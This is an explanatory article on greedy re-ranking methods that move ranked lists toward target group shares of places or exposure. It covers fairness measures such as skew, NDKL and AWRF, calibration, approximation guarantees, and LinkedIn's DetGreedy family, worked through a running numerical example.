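# Greedy re-ranking toward target group exposure

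## What does it mean for a ranking to match group proportions?

Search engines, job sites and recommendation systems show people or items in an ordered list, and the entries near the top get most of the attention. Greedy re-ranking toward target group exposure is a family of methods that reorder such a list after a model has scored the candidates, without changing the model or its scores. These methods fill the list one position at a time from the top, picking each candidate so that every group's share so far of places or attention moves toward a chosen target. A group is the set of candidates with the same value of an attribute such as gender, and in most of this research every candidate belongs to exactly one group.

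The best-known use is in hiring. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) described the re-ranking methods that their employer, LinkedIn, had built for its recruiter search tool. Researchers count two different things and call both proportionality, so whether such a method has worked depends on which one they count.

### From scores to an order

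These systems all sort by a score, which can come from a simple formula. *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) describes a hypothetical university that adds up an applicant's school grades and two admission-test results, each on a scale from 1 to 5, so an applicant with 4, 5 and 5 scores 14. In other systems, a model learns the score from past cases, for instance by using earlier students' records to predict a new applicant's final marks. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (Pitoura, Stefanidis and Koutrika, 2021) explains that recommenders estimate how much a user will like each item and list the items with the highest estimates.

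Suppose each applicant's score is a probability of relevance, so that 0.77 means that 77% of the employers who type a given query would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by score then gives employers the highest possible expected benefit, as long as they pay less attention to lower positions. This rule, the Probability Ranking Principle, was about four decades old when Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, asked whether benefit to the searcher should still be the only consideration when the list contains people.

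A candidate can rise in a ranking only if another falls, whereas a classifier accepts or rejects each candidate separately. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that fairness definitions built for classifiers therefore carry over imperfectly to software that matches candidates to jobs. Such software returns an ordered shortlist, in which tenth place is worth much less than first.

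### Attention falls faster than the scores

Readers tend to consider only the top few entries of a list, which researchers call position bias. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, cite estimates that the first result on Google draws about 30% of all clicks and the first page about 90%. The pattern largely persists when the results are reversed, so the position itself attracts attention.

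Nobody outside a company usually knows the true pattern for its service, so most researchers put a simple curve in its place. The attention weight of position k is

$$w_k = \frac{1}{\log_2(k+1)}$$

which comes to 1.00, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36 for the first six positions. The curve comes from older measures of search quality and remains in common use: Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, adopted it in November 2026.

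Singh and Joachims use six job applicants to show how such a curve magnifies a small difference in scores. Three men have scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. The averages differ by 0.03, or just under 4%. In score order, the men take positions 1 to 3, with an average attention weight of 0.71, and the women take positions 4 to 6, with an average of 0.39. Singh and Joachims describe this as 30% less exposure for the women, which fits the absolute difference of 0.32, but as a proportion, the women's average is 45% below the men's. Even if the gap in scores shrank to one part in a million, the exposure gap would not change, because sorting uses only the order of the scores.

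### A share of places and a share of exposure

Ten candidates belong to two groups. Group A has scores of 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.86, 0.80 and 0.70, and group B has 0.88, 0.84, 0.78 and 0.72. The list has six positions. The target, or the share each group should receive, is 60% for A and 40% for B. This target might come from the make-up of the qualified pool, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. Ranking the candidates by score gives A A A B A B.

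Each row of the table describes group B in a prefix of that list, meaning the first k positions. The next part defines the quantities in the last two columns.

| k | Score | Group | Attention weight | B's share of places | B's share of exposure | Skew of B | Divergence from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | A | 1.000 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0.511 |
| 2 | 0.92 | A | 0.631 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0.511 |
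| 3 | 0.90 | A | 0.500 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 0.511 |
| 4 | 0.88 | B | 0.431 | 25.0% | 16.8% | −0.470 | 0.050 |
| 5 | 0.86 | A | 0.387 | 20.0% | 14.6% | −0.693 | 0.092 |
| 6 | 0.84 | B | 0.356 | 33.3% | 23.8% | −0.182 | 0.009 |

Group B ends with two of the six places, or 33.3%. Its exposure is the sum of the attention weights of the positions that its members hold:

$$E_g(k) = \sum_{i \le k,\ \text{item } i \text{ in } g} w_i$$

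For B that is 0.431 + 0.356 = 0.787, out of a total of 3.305 for the whole list, or 23.8%. Against a target of 40%, B is 7 points short on places and 16 points short on exposure. The exposure deficit puts the second shortfall in units of attention. It is the exposure a group should have had by position k, minus what it has had:

$$D_g(k) = p_g \sum_{i \le k} w_i \; - \; E_g(k)$$

where p_g is the group's target share. After three positions B should have had 0.4 × 2.131 = 0.852 and has had nothing, so its deficit is 0.852. By the end of the list the deficit has shrunk to 0.535.

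A list can match a group's target share of places exactly and still miss its target share of exposure by a wide margin. If group B is due 40%, the lists A A A B B and B B A A A both give it two of the five places, but the first gives it 27.7% of the exposure and the second 55.3%. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (Pelegrina and Pelissari, 2026) treats proportional representation and exposure as separate perspectives on fairness. It adds a third, which is whether the better-qualified candidate ranks higher when two candidates from different groups are compared.

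Requiring the right proportion in every prefix, as well as in the whole list, can narrow the exposure gap without closing it. Zehlike and colleagues illustrate this rule with a university that has four men and four women as applicants and interviews the top four. Sorting by score selects three men and one woman. Swapping in a second woman gives man, man, woman, woman, which is proportional as a set. Exchanging the middle two gives man, woman, man, woman, which is as close to proportional as each prefix allows. On the standard attention curve, the women receive 36.3% of the exposure in the first of these two lists and 41.4% in the second. Their share is still well under half in the second list because a man holds the better position in each successive pair.

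All of these exposure figures depend on the attention curve. Sapiezynski and colleagues point out that the usual curve flattens too early. On a list of 100 results, it assigns more attention to the last eight combined than to the first. It also has no parameters, so it gives the same attention pattern for someone checking a film time as for a recruiter working through résumés. Sapiezynski and colleagues prefer a curve whose steepness an auditor can set. In their trials on a résumé search engine, a dating service and Google search, the choice of curve changed whether a ranking was found to be biased and in which direction.

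The six-place example also depends on how readers divide their attention. If they study all six entries equally, B's share of exposure in A A A B A B equals its share of places, 33.3%. If each position gets half the attention of the one above it, B's share drops to 7.9%. In B A A A A B, B gets 33.3% of the exposure under equal attention, 41.0% on the logarithmic curve and 52.4% under halving. Against a 40% target, the same list therefore gives B too little exposure, about the right amount or too much. Sapiezynski and colleagues would lean toward assuming equal attention for lists this short, reasoning that people can hold about seven items in mind and will probably read them all. On that view, position starts to matter only in longer lists.

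### Measuring the distance from the target

LinkedIn's engineers wrote their requirement in terms of places. The floor condition requires every prefix of length k to hold at least ⌊p_g · k⌋ members of each group, where the half-brackets mean rounding down. The ceiling condition requires it to hold at most ⌈p_g · k⌉, rounding up. Rounding is necessary because, with a 60/40 target, a prefix can match exactly only if its length is a multiple of five. For B, the floors at positions 1 to 6 are 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 2. The counts in score order are 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and 2, so it fails at positions 3 and 5. With only two groups, the conditions coincide because B falls below its floor exactly where A exceeds its ceiling.

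To say how far a list misses, Geyik and colleagues define the skew of a group in the top k as the natural logarithm of its actual share over its target share:

$$\text{Skew}_g@k = \ln\frac{s_g(k)}{p_g}$$

Here s_g(k) is the group's share of the first k places. A skew of zero means the share matches the target, and a negative skew means the group has too few places. Because of the logarithm, half the target and double the target are equally far from zero, at −0.69 and +0.69. (The paper's worked example gives ln 0.5 as −0.3, which is the base-10 value.) In the six-place list, B has a skew of ln(0.333/0.4) = −0.182 and A has ln(0.667/0.6) = +0.105. MinSkew@k is the lowest skew of any group, which here is B's −0.182. It cannot be positive, because the shares and the targets both sum to 1.

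Skew is easy to read, but its weakness is that it depends on the choice of k. In the example, MinSkew is −0.470 at position 4, −0.693 at position 5 and −0.182 at position 6, so choosing k = 5 instead of k = 6 makes the same list look almost four times as skewed. B has no members in the first three positions, so the logarithm is undefined there and anyone computing the measure has to patch it. A company that shows 25 results per page has a reason to choose k = 25, but without such a reason the choice is arbitrary. The order within the top k also has no effect on skew.

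NDKL, short for normalized discounted cumulative Kullback–Leibler divergence, removes the need to choose. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far one set of shares lies from another and equals zero when they agree. NDKL computes it for every prefix and takes an average in which early prefixes count for more:

$$\text{NDKL} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k \sum_g s_g(k)\,\ln\frac{s_g(k)}{p_g}, \qquad Z = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k$$

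At position 4, for example, the shares are 75% and 25%. The divergence is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.6) + 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.4) = 0.167 − 0.118 = 0.050, and multiplying this by the attention weight of 0.431 gives a contribution of 0.021. Adding all six contributions and dividing by 3.305 gives an NDKL of 0.348. The first three positions, where only A appears, account for about 95% of it.

The score-ordered list's NDKL of 0.348 is about twice 0.164, the lowest value possible with six places and a 60/40 target. *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* (2025) gives the measure's range as 0 to the logarithm of 1 over the smallest target share, which is ln 2.5 = 0.92 here. No real list can reach 0, because the first prefix holds only one candidate and is therefore always 100% one group. This penalty shrinks as lists grow, because the first place carries 30% of the total weight in a list of six and under 1% in a list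 of 1,000. NDKL values from short and long lists are therefore not directly comparable.

NDKL also does not show which group is ranked too low. Geyik and colleagues note that with a 50/50 target, a list that pushes men down and the same list with the genders swapped have the same NDKL, so they also report skew.

NDKL measures each group's share of places rather than its share of exposure, even though its formula contains the attention weights. The weights apply to whole prefixes, and the quantity inside each prefix is still a share of places. The arrangement with the minimum NDKL of 0.164 is A B A B A A, which gives B only 32.1% of the exposure. Changing the last A to a B raises NDKL by about a thousandth but lifts B's exposure to 42.9%, moving it from below the exposure target to above it.

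The searcher's side of the bargain needs its own measure, and the standard one is NDCG, normalized discounted cumulative gain. It weights each item's score by the attention its position receives and divides the sum by the highest value that any order could reach:

$$\text{NDCG} = \frac{\sum_k w_k \cdot \text{score}_k}{\max_{\text{orders}} \sum_k w_k \cdot \text{score}_k}$$

Ranking by score gives an NDCG of 1 by definition. Swapping the candidates in positions 3 and 4 of the example, who score 0.90 and 0.88, lowers NDCG to 0.9995 and raises B's exposure from 23.8% to 25.9%. When neighboring scores are close, a swap can noticeably change a group's exposure while barely lowering NDCG.

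### What comparisons of the measures have found

The prefix approach goes back to *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs* (Yang and Stoyanovich, 2016), which compares a protected group's share of the top 10, the top 20 and so on with its share of the whole ranking. The paper measures the gap in three ways, each scaled from 0 (best) to 1 (worst): a plain difference (rND), a ratio (rRD) and the Kullback–Leibler divergence (rKL), the forerunner of NDKL. Scores on different measures are not directly comparable. When nearly 7,000 criminal defendants were ranked by number of prior arrests, with race as the protected attribute, the same ranking received 0.23 on rND and 0.04 on rKL. The ratio is meaningful only for groups that make up at most half of the population, so Yang and Stoyanovich could not apply it to black defendants, who were 51% of the data.

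*Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings* (Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues, 2022) examines more systematically what one can conclude from a score. It lists thirteen properties that a measure of group fairness might have and checks eleven measures against them. The prefix measures satisfied one property, staying within fixed limits. So did attention-weighted rank fairness (AWRF), which adds up each group's share of exposure over the whole list and takes the distance between those shares and the target. None of these measures shows which group is at a disadvantage. Their extreme values also shift with the length of the list and the relative size of the groups, so comparing scores across searches is unsafe.

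They also found that when a group is a very small minority, a ranking that puts it last can still score close to perfect. For example, in a list of ten with a 10% target and one minority candidate, that candidate gets 6.4% of the exposure in last place, which is 3.6 points below the target, and 22.0% in first place, which is 12 points above it. By an unsigned distance, the list with the candidate last is therefore more than three times closer to fair than the list with the candidate first. A signed measure shows which group is behind. One such measure is the exposure difference, which subtracts one group's average exposure per member from the other's. In the running example it is −0.22 for B, and the minus sign means that B is behind. However, Schumacher and colleagues found that the size of this difference also varies with list length and group proportions.

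Disagreement about scale would matter less if all the measures ranked competing systems in the same order. Raj and Ekstrand (2020) tested this in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, using four book recommenders serving 5,000 users and three sets of academic search systems, of 14, 23 and 5 systems. The orderings differed substantially, and pairs of measures that gave similar orderings on one dataset often gave different ones on another. Some of this is expected because the measures have different aims. Several tie a group's fair share of exposure to the relevance of its items, while others ignore relevance.

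The same study dropped the entire prefix family because real data often lack group labels, and a measure first computed at position 10 gives a perfect fairness score to any list with fewer than ten labeled items. NDKL is computed at every position, so it avoids this problem, but it still needs the labels. For single lists, Raj and Ekstrand recommended AWRF because it works with more than two groups, uncertain membership and any attention curve.

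More recent evidence is more favorable to NDKL and AWRF, the two measures that matter most for greedy re-ranking. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiments of *Breaking the Dyadic Barrier* on six networks. The systems suggest new connections between people, and the groups are types of pair, such as two women or a woman and a man. The study scored lists of 1,000 suggestions on both measures. A greedy re-ranker called MORAL, which picks each entry to minimize the divergence from the target, cut NDKL by 66.9% and AWRF by 92.6% compared with the same predictions before re-ranking. Because MORAL minimizes the same divergence that NDKL averages, the drop in NDKL alone would prove little. The drop in AWRF is better evidence that exposure changed. However, long lists make the target easier to match, because gaining or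 losing one place hardly changes a group's exposure in a list of 1,000 but can change its share by ten points in a list of six.

Oldenburg and colleagues also found that the published code departed from the published definitions. The code based the target on the proportions of individuals, while the paper's definition used proportions of pairs. When they implemented the definitions as written, DetConstSort, one of LinkedIn's re-rankers, had an NDKL of 0.03 on one social network, compared with 0.23 in the original paper. That gap is larger than most differences between competing methods, so NDKL figures from separate papers are comparable only if their code is known to agree. Even when the code is right, a low NDKL shows only that a ranking closely matches its target. MORAL's target was the existing mix of connections in each network, so if past discrimination shaped that mix, a ranking with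 an NDKL near zero reproduces the effects of that discrimination.

Group measures also ignore how exposure is divided within a group. A platform could give small sellers exactly their target share of exposure while one of them receives nearly all of it. Li and colleagues use an index from the economics of inequality to split total unevenness into a part between groups and a part within them. On three real datasets, they found methods with similar total scores where one method's unevenness was mostly between groups and another's was mostly within them. The index has a parameter that shifts emphasis from the least exposed providers to the most exposed, and changing it reversed which method looked fairer more than once.

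Individual fairness measures are not substitutes for group fairness measures. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) compared the two kinds on how evenly recommenders serve their users, and found that no individual measure consistently ranked the models the same way as any group measure. The most stable pair had a rank correlation of 0.71 to 0.79, below the study's threshold of 0.9 for treating two measures as interchangeable.

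## How does a greedy method steer exposure one position at a time?

A greedy re-ranker fills each position from the group with the largest exposure deficit, meaning the group furthest behind its target. It is called "greedy" because it picks the best option at each step and never revisits a choice.

### The steps

The algorithm starts with the candidates divided by group and sorted by score within each group. At each position k, it does the following:

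1. For every group, it works out the exposure due by the end of position k and subtracts the exposure from the positions already filled.
2. It picks the group with the largest result, among those that still have members.
3. It places that group's highest-scoring remaining member at position k and adds the attention weight of k to the group's exposure.

In symbols, the number compared in step 2 is

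$$d_g(k) = p_g \sum_{i \le k} w_i \; - \; E_g(k-1)$$

This is the deficit just before the method fills position k. The table uses the ten candidates from the running example, with targets of 60% for A and 40% for B.

| k | A's deficit | B's deficit | Placed | Score | B's share of exposure so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.400 | A | 0.95 | 0% |
| 2 | −0.021 | 0.652 | B | 0.88 | 38.7% |
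| 3 | 0.279 | 0.221 | A | 0.92 | 29.6% |
| 4 | 0.037 | 0.394 | B | 0.84 | 41.4% |
| 5 | 0.269 | 0.118 | A | 0.90 | 36.0% |
| 6 | 0.096 | 0.260 | B | 0.78 | 42.9% |

The result is A B A B A B. Group B gets 42.9% of the exposure, compared with 23.8% in score order, and NDCG falls from 1 to 0.987. Most candidates only change places, but the member of A who scores 0.86, fifth in score order, drops off the list, and a member of B who scores 0.78 joins it.

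### Why the best remaining member goes first

Step 3 considers only one candidate per group, and a short argument shows that nothing is lost by this. Suppose a list has two members of B in the wrong order, with the lower score s at position i and the higher score t at a later position j. Exchange them. B still holds positions i and j, so every group's exposure in every prefix stays the same. The attention-weighted sum of scores changes by

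$$(w_i - w_j)(t - s)$$

which cannot be negative, because attention does not rise down the list. In the example, putting the 0.84 candidate ahead of the 0.88 candidate would cost 0.200 × 0.04 = 0.008 and leave the balance exactly as it was. LinkedIn's DetGreedy, which counts places instead of exposure, also considers only the best remaining member of each group.

The argument holds only if the groups are disjoint and the measure of balance ignores scores. If the targets cover both gender and age, swapping a younger woman with an older one doesn't change women's exposure but shifts exposure between the age groups. Some researchers multiply each position's attention by the candidate's relevance before comparing groups, in which case a swap within one group can also change the balance.

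The simpler method of adding a fixed bonus to group B's scores and then sorting cannot produce A B A B A B here. The bonus must be under 0.07 to keep B's best candidate (0.88) below the 0.95 in first place, but over 0.08 to lift B's third candidate (0.78) above A's fourth (0.86). In *Scoring Is Not Enough*, Singh, Kash and Ohannessian (2026) prove a more general result for a measure that compares the two groups' relevance-weighted exposure per member. In some cases, no rule that scores each item separately can reach the best trade-off between usefulness and fairness, even if the rule takes the item's group into account. Their proof uses groups whose members are all alike, so a scoring rule can only put all of one group first or all of the other, and for either order, some mix of candidates makes it the wrong choice. A greedy re-ranker avoids this limitation because a candidate's chance at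 a position depends on who is already above.

### A running balance, not the smallest final error

The greedy list is not the best possible list for either exposure or NDCG. A A B B B A gives B 39.9% of the exposure, and no other arrangement of the two groups in six places comes closer to the 40% target. The greedy list overshoots the target by 2.9 points, and its NDCG is slightly lower, at 0.9872 compared with 0.9877.

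However, A A B B B A leaves B out of the top two. After the second position, B's deficit is 0.652 in that list and 0.021 in the greedy one. A reader who stops there sees nobody from B and misses the later correction. NDKL, which averages over prefixes, is therefore better (lower) for the greedy list, at 0.165 versus 0.268. The greedy method keeps the running balance small at each step, and the final error is the last value of that balance.

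If only the final exposure total matters, one could search every possible pattern of groups for the best result. The order within each group is already settled, so six places and two groups allow at most 64 patterns. A page of 25 results allows up to about 34 million, and this limit doubles with each further place. The greedy method takes far less computation. For two groups, Singh and colleagues report that it needs one sort, which takes time proportional to m log m for m items, followed by a single pass through the list. With more groups, each position needs one comparison per group. If the list is already sorted by score, splitting it by group preserves the order, so the sort is unnecessary.

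Beam search is a compromise between the two. It extends several partial lists at once and keeps only the few most promising after each position. Singh and colleagues compared it with greedy selection on artificial queries of eight items, few enough to check every order. Greedy selection came close to the best possible trade-off when usefulness had more than half the weight in the objective, but did worse when fairness had most of the weight. In that case, beam search with four partial lists stayed closer to the optimum. Their objective scores the fairness of the whole list, so it penalizes short-sighted choices that would be correct under a running balance.

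### How large the error can get

With two groups, the greedy error has a simple limit. Let a and b be the two deficits just before position k goes to anyone. They add up to the attention weight of that position, because the targets sum to 1 and everything earlier cancels:

$$a + b = w_k$$

Suppose b is larger, so B gets the position. B's deficit becomes b − w_k, which equals −a, and A's deficit stays at a. One group is now behind by as much as the other is ahead, and the error is |a|, where a is the smaller of the two starting deficits.

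If a is zero or positive, it is at most half of w_k, since it is the smaller of two numbers that add up to w_k. If a is negative, group A was already ahead of its target. It has now gone one more position without a place while the exposure due to it has grown, so it is less far ahead than before. Each step therefore leaves an error of at most half the current weight, or else reduces the error that was already there. The error starts at zero, so for both groups and every k

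$$|D_g(k)| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\max_i w_i$$

On the standard curve, the limit on the error is 0.5. With a 50/50 target, any method reaches this limit after the first position, because one group receives all of that position's exposure. In the running example, the error is largest after the first position, at 0.4, and is 0.096 after the last.

The limit matters less in longer lists because it stays fixed while total exposure grows. An exposure of 0.5 is 15.1% of the total in a list of six, 11.0% in a list of ten and 2.4% in a list of 100. A service that produces many lists can also carry the leftover deficit from one list to the next.

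This limit does not hold for three or more groups. If three groups are each due a third of the exposure, the group that takes first place is immediately 0.667 ahead of its target.

The limit also assumes that neither group runs out of members. When one does, the algorithm skips it and fills the remaining positions from the other groups. If B had only its 0.88 candidate, the list would be A B A A A A, with 19.1% of the exposure for B and a final deficit of 0.691. A re-ranker cannot fix this because the pool has too few B candidates. Running out near the end can be harmless. If the greedy method ranks all ten candidates in the example, B's fourth and last member takes position 8 and A gets the final two. A would have received those positions anyway based on the deficits, and B finishes with 38.1% of the exposure.

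### Weighing balance against score

Choosing by deficit alone ignores how much score a choice gives up. If B is a hair further behind than A, B gets the place even when its best remaining candidate scores far lower. Many greedy re-rankers therefore choose the candidate with the highest value of

$$\lambda \cdot \text{score} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \text{balance}$$

where λ (lambda) is a number between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the result is ordinary score order. With the group's deficit as the balance term, λ = 0 gives the method described so far. The running example comes out as follows:

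| λ | Order | B's share of exposure | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.67 | A B A B A B | 42.9% | 0.9872 |
| 0.80 | A B A B A A | 32.1% | 0.9967 |
| 0.90 | A B A A B A | 30.8% | 0.9976 |
| 0.95 | A A B A B A | 26.8% | 0.9993 |
| 1 | A A A B A B | 23.8% | 1 |

Changing λ has no effect over two-thirds of its range. The deficits differ by tenths and the scores by hundredths, so the scores affect the ranking only when λ is high. B's share then drops from 42.9% to 32.1% in one step, skipping the 40% target. A value of λ that works well for one scoring model can therefore be useless for another whose scores have a different spread.

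The formula is based on maximal marginal relevance, which Jaime Carbonell and Jade Goldstein introduced in 1998 for search results and summaries. They wanted to avoid listing near-copies of the same document. Their rule next picks the document with the highest score, which is λ times its similarity to the query minus (1 − λ) times its similarity to the closest document already chosen.

Steck (2018), in *Calibrated Recommendations*, replaced the penalty for repetition with a penalty for missing a target. Harald Steck worked at Netflix, and his groups were film genres. If someone has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, a recommender that aims only for accuracy may list ten romances, because even the tenth-best romance can be a safer bet than the best action film. Steck called a list calibrated if its genres match the viewer's history, here about 70% to 30%. His greedy procedure starts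 with an empty list and repeatedly appends the film that most improves

$$(1-\lambda)\sum_i \text{score}_i \; - \; \lambda \sum_g p_g \ln\frac{p_g}{q_g}$$

where q_g is the genre's share of the list so far. Steck's λ sits on the balance term, so his 0.99 corresponds to 0.01 in the table above. Kaya and Bridge (2019), in *A Comparison of Calibrated and Intent-Aware Recommendations*, write the rule film by film with λ in the same place.

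The penalty is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that swaps the target and actual shares relative to NDKL. With this order, a target genre missing from the list makes the divergence infinite, so Steck mixes 1% of the target into the list's shares before computing it.

Steck tested the method on film ratings from about 140,000 users. With equal weight on the two terms, the average divergence in the top ten fell from 0.677 to 0.274. Recall, the share of the films each user later played that appeared in the top ten, fell from 0.209 to 0.199. With 0.99 of the weight on balance, the divergence was 0.054 and recall was 0.090. Steck's formulas allow for attention weights, but he left them out of these experiments, so the results measure the number of films from each genre, not their exposure. He also suggested giving balance little weight at the top of the list and more further down, to protect the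 most accurate recommendations. That would be counterproductive for exposure, because the top positions get most of the attention.

Other methods do not use a weighted sum. In 2012, Van Dang and Bruce Croft diversified search results with a procedure for allocating parliamentary seats after an election, a method Steck discusses as a forerunner of his own. Gao and Shah (2020), in *Toward creating a fairer ranking in search engine results*, divide a query's results into groups by topic and take the top remaining result from whichever group is short of its target count. To add variety, they instead pick a group at random with a small probability ε (epsilon), which is not a weight on relevance.

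Gao and Shah's last step sorts the chosen results back into their original order, which undoes much of the effect on exposure. With ε at zero, the procedure picks the same six candidates from the running example as the deficit method. Sorting them by score gives A A A B B B, and B's share of exposure falls from 42.9% to 35.5%. On 100 Google queries, with equal numbers from each topic as the target, a standard quality score for the top ten rose from 0.847 to 0.948. They conclude that fairness need not reduce relevance. But the score also rewards covering several subtopics, so it would tend to favor a mixed list regardless of any change in relevance.

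### What is proved when attention decays

Steck also offered a guarantee that a greedy list achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible value. It comes from a classic theorem about sets with diminishing returns (called submodularity), where adding an item to a larger set never helps more than adding it to a smaller one. A set has no order, so the theorem covers calibration only if every position gets equal attention.

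Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2023), in *Calibrated Recommendations for Users with Decaying Attention*, identified this gap and also pointed out that the function behind Steck's guarantee can be positive or negative, depending on the attention weights. In one of their examples, the greedy list has a value of −0.20 and the best list has a value of +0.11, so expressing one as a percentage of the other is meaningless.

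The same researchers had already proposed a replacement for submodularity that takes order into account. Kleinberg, Ryu and Tardos (2022), in *Ordered Submodularity and its Applications to Diversifying Recommendations*, call a function f on lists ordered-submodular if, for any opening X, any ending Y and any two items s and t,

$$f(Xs) - f(X) \;\ge\; f(XsY) - f(XtY)$$

The inequality means that the immediate gain from putting s next (the left side) is at least as large as the loss to a finished list from having t in that place instead (the right side).

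It follows that greedy selection achieves at least half of the best value. To see this, we replace the items in the best list with the greedy choices, one position at a time from the top. By the inequality, each replacement lowers the list's value by at most what the best list's item would have gained at that point, and the greedy choice gained at least as much. The total loss is therefore no more than the value of the finished greedy list. If the greedy list is worth G and the best list V, then G ≥ V − G, so G is at least V/2.

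For ordered-submodular functions in general, a greedy method can't be guaranteed to achieve more than half the optimal value. Suppose half of a service's users look only at the first film and want film 1, while the other half look at the first two films and want film 2. Either film would satisfy half the users if placed first, so a greedy method may break the tie in favor of film 2. Film 1 then comes second, where the users who want it never look. This order satisfies only half the users, while the reverse order would satisfy all of them.

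Calibration allows a better result. The 2023 paper measures the match between a target and a list by their overlap,

$$\sum_g \sqrt{p_g \, q_g}$$

where q_g is the group's share of attention. The overlap is 1 for a perfect match and lower otherwise, and it is never negative. If each item belongs to one genre and no genre runs out, adding whichever genre raises the overlap most achieves at least two-thirds of the best value. The proof treats each genre as a bin that the algorithm fills with attention weight. When the algorithm puts weight in the wrong bin, later positions can usually make up for at least half of it, because their weights are smaller and easier to divide. Where they cannot, the mistake was small to begin with. Each step then costs at most half of what it gained, so V − G/2 takes the place of V − G in the earlier argument.

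The guarantee weakens gradually as the inputs become less accurate. If every target and attention weight is off by up to 10%, it falls from 0.667 to 0.551. For items that mix several genres, Kleinberg and colleagues prove the 63% figure for a more elaborate algorithm, which does not fill the list one position at a time. They leave open whether two-thirds is the best possible guarantee for the simple greedy method.

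These theorems apply to a greedy method that maximizes overlap, not to one that picks the largest deficit, although both produce A B A B A B in the running example. They also do not apply directly to the weighted form. Adding attention-weighted scores to the overlap keeps the function ordered-submodular, but the proof allows the same item to appear more than once. This is reasonable when the item is a genre with plenty of films, but a job applicant with an individual score can appear only once.

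In simulations with up to five positions and 10,000 random cases per setting, greedy selection with one genre per item averaged more than 99.5% of the best overlap, and its worst result was 93.2%. These figures are less impressive than they look, because overlap can be high even when exposure is far from the target. In the running example, the plain score order leaves B far short of its target but still has an overlap of 0.985. A list with nobody from B has an overlap of √0.6, or 0.775, and would satisfy the two-thirds guarantee. For two groups with enough members, the limit of half an attention weight is much more informative.

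## How do LinkedIn's four re-ranking algorithms work?

The deficit method from the last section puts balance first and uses scores only to choose within a group. LinkedIn's engineers instead made balance a limit and used scores to make any choice the limit left open. The limit consists of the floor and ceiling from the first section, which apply to the number of places each group gets, regardless of how much attention those places receive. The ceiling keeps one group from crowding out the others, but Geyik and colleagues consider the floor more important because it guarantees every group a minimum. They call an algorithm feasible if it never breaks a floor, for any query and at any position.

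LinkedIn's four algorithms are DetGreedy, DetCons, DetRelaxed and DetConstSort. "Det" is short for deterministic, meaning the same candidates and targets always give the same list. All four start from the same sorted groups as the deficit method and assume that no group runs out of members. If one does, the paper suggests moving to the next-best group.

### DetGreedy

At each position k, DetGreedy does the following:

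1. It looks for groups that will be below their floor at k unless they get this place. If there are any, the place goes to the one whose best remaining candidate has the highest score.
2. If there are none, it looks at all the groups still under their ceiling at k and again takes the one whose best remaining candidate has the highest score.

The table follows the running example, with targets of 60% for A and 40% for B.

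| k | Floors (A, B) | Ceilings (A, B) | Group due a place | Placed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | none | A | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | none | A | 0.92 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 | B | B | 0.88 |
| 4 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 | none | A | 0.90 |
| 5 | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | B | B | 0.84 |
| 6 | 3, 2 | 4, 3 | none | A | 0.86 |

The result is A A B A B A. The floors override the scores at positions 3 and 5, and in each case the candidate from B scores 0.02 less than the candidate from A who would otherwise have ranked there.

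Step 2 always finds an eligible group, because only k − 1 people are on the list before position k and the ceilings at k add up to at least k. Both steps pick only from groups that are under their ceiling, so DetGreedy never exceeds a ceiling, however many groups there are, although it may miss a floor.

### DetCons and DetRelaxed

DetGreedy accounts for a floor only when it applies to the next position. Geyik and colleagues illustrate the risk with three groups whose targets are 55%, 30% and 15%. The first nine positions hold five, three and one of their members, respectively. At position 10, every group has met its floor, and the first and third groups are both under their ceilings, so DetGreedy would choose whichever of the two has the better candidate. But the first group's floor rises to six at position 11, while the third group's doesn't rise to two until position 14, so giving position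 10 to the first group is safer.

DetCons, the "conservative" version, makes that choice. It keeps step 1 of DetGreedy and changes step 2. Among the groups under their ceiling, it picks the one with the smallest value of

$$\frac{\lceil p_g \, k \rceil}{p_g}$$

This ratio is a deadline, the point in the list at which the floor will require the group's next member. A group that has met its floor but not its ceiling holds one place fewer than ⌈p_g · k⌉, so the numerator is the number its next member will have (second, third and so on). Dividing by the target share converts that number into a point in the list. The deadline is 6/0.55 = 10.9 for the first group above and 2/0.15 = 13.3 for the third. This step uses scores only to pick the best remaining candidate within each group.

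DetRelaxed gives scores more influence than DetCons does. Positions are whole numbers, so it rounds each group's deadline up, treating 10.9 as 11. If several groups share the earliest rounded deadline, it picks the highest-scoring candidate among them. With the same three targets, both algorithms give the first place to the 55% group. At position 2, the deadlines are 3.6 for that group and 3.3 for the 30% group. DetCons picks the 30% group, while DetRelaxed rounds both deadlines up to 4 and picks the higher-scoring candidate from the two groups.

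With only two groups, the two algorithms can differ only when the deadlines are exactly equal. Suppose A's next member is its a-th, B's is its b-th, and both fall due strictly between positions m − 1 and m. Because the targets add up to 1, a + b would also lie strictly between m − 1 and m, which is impossible because a + b is a whole number.

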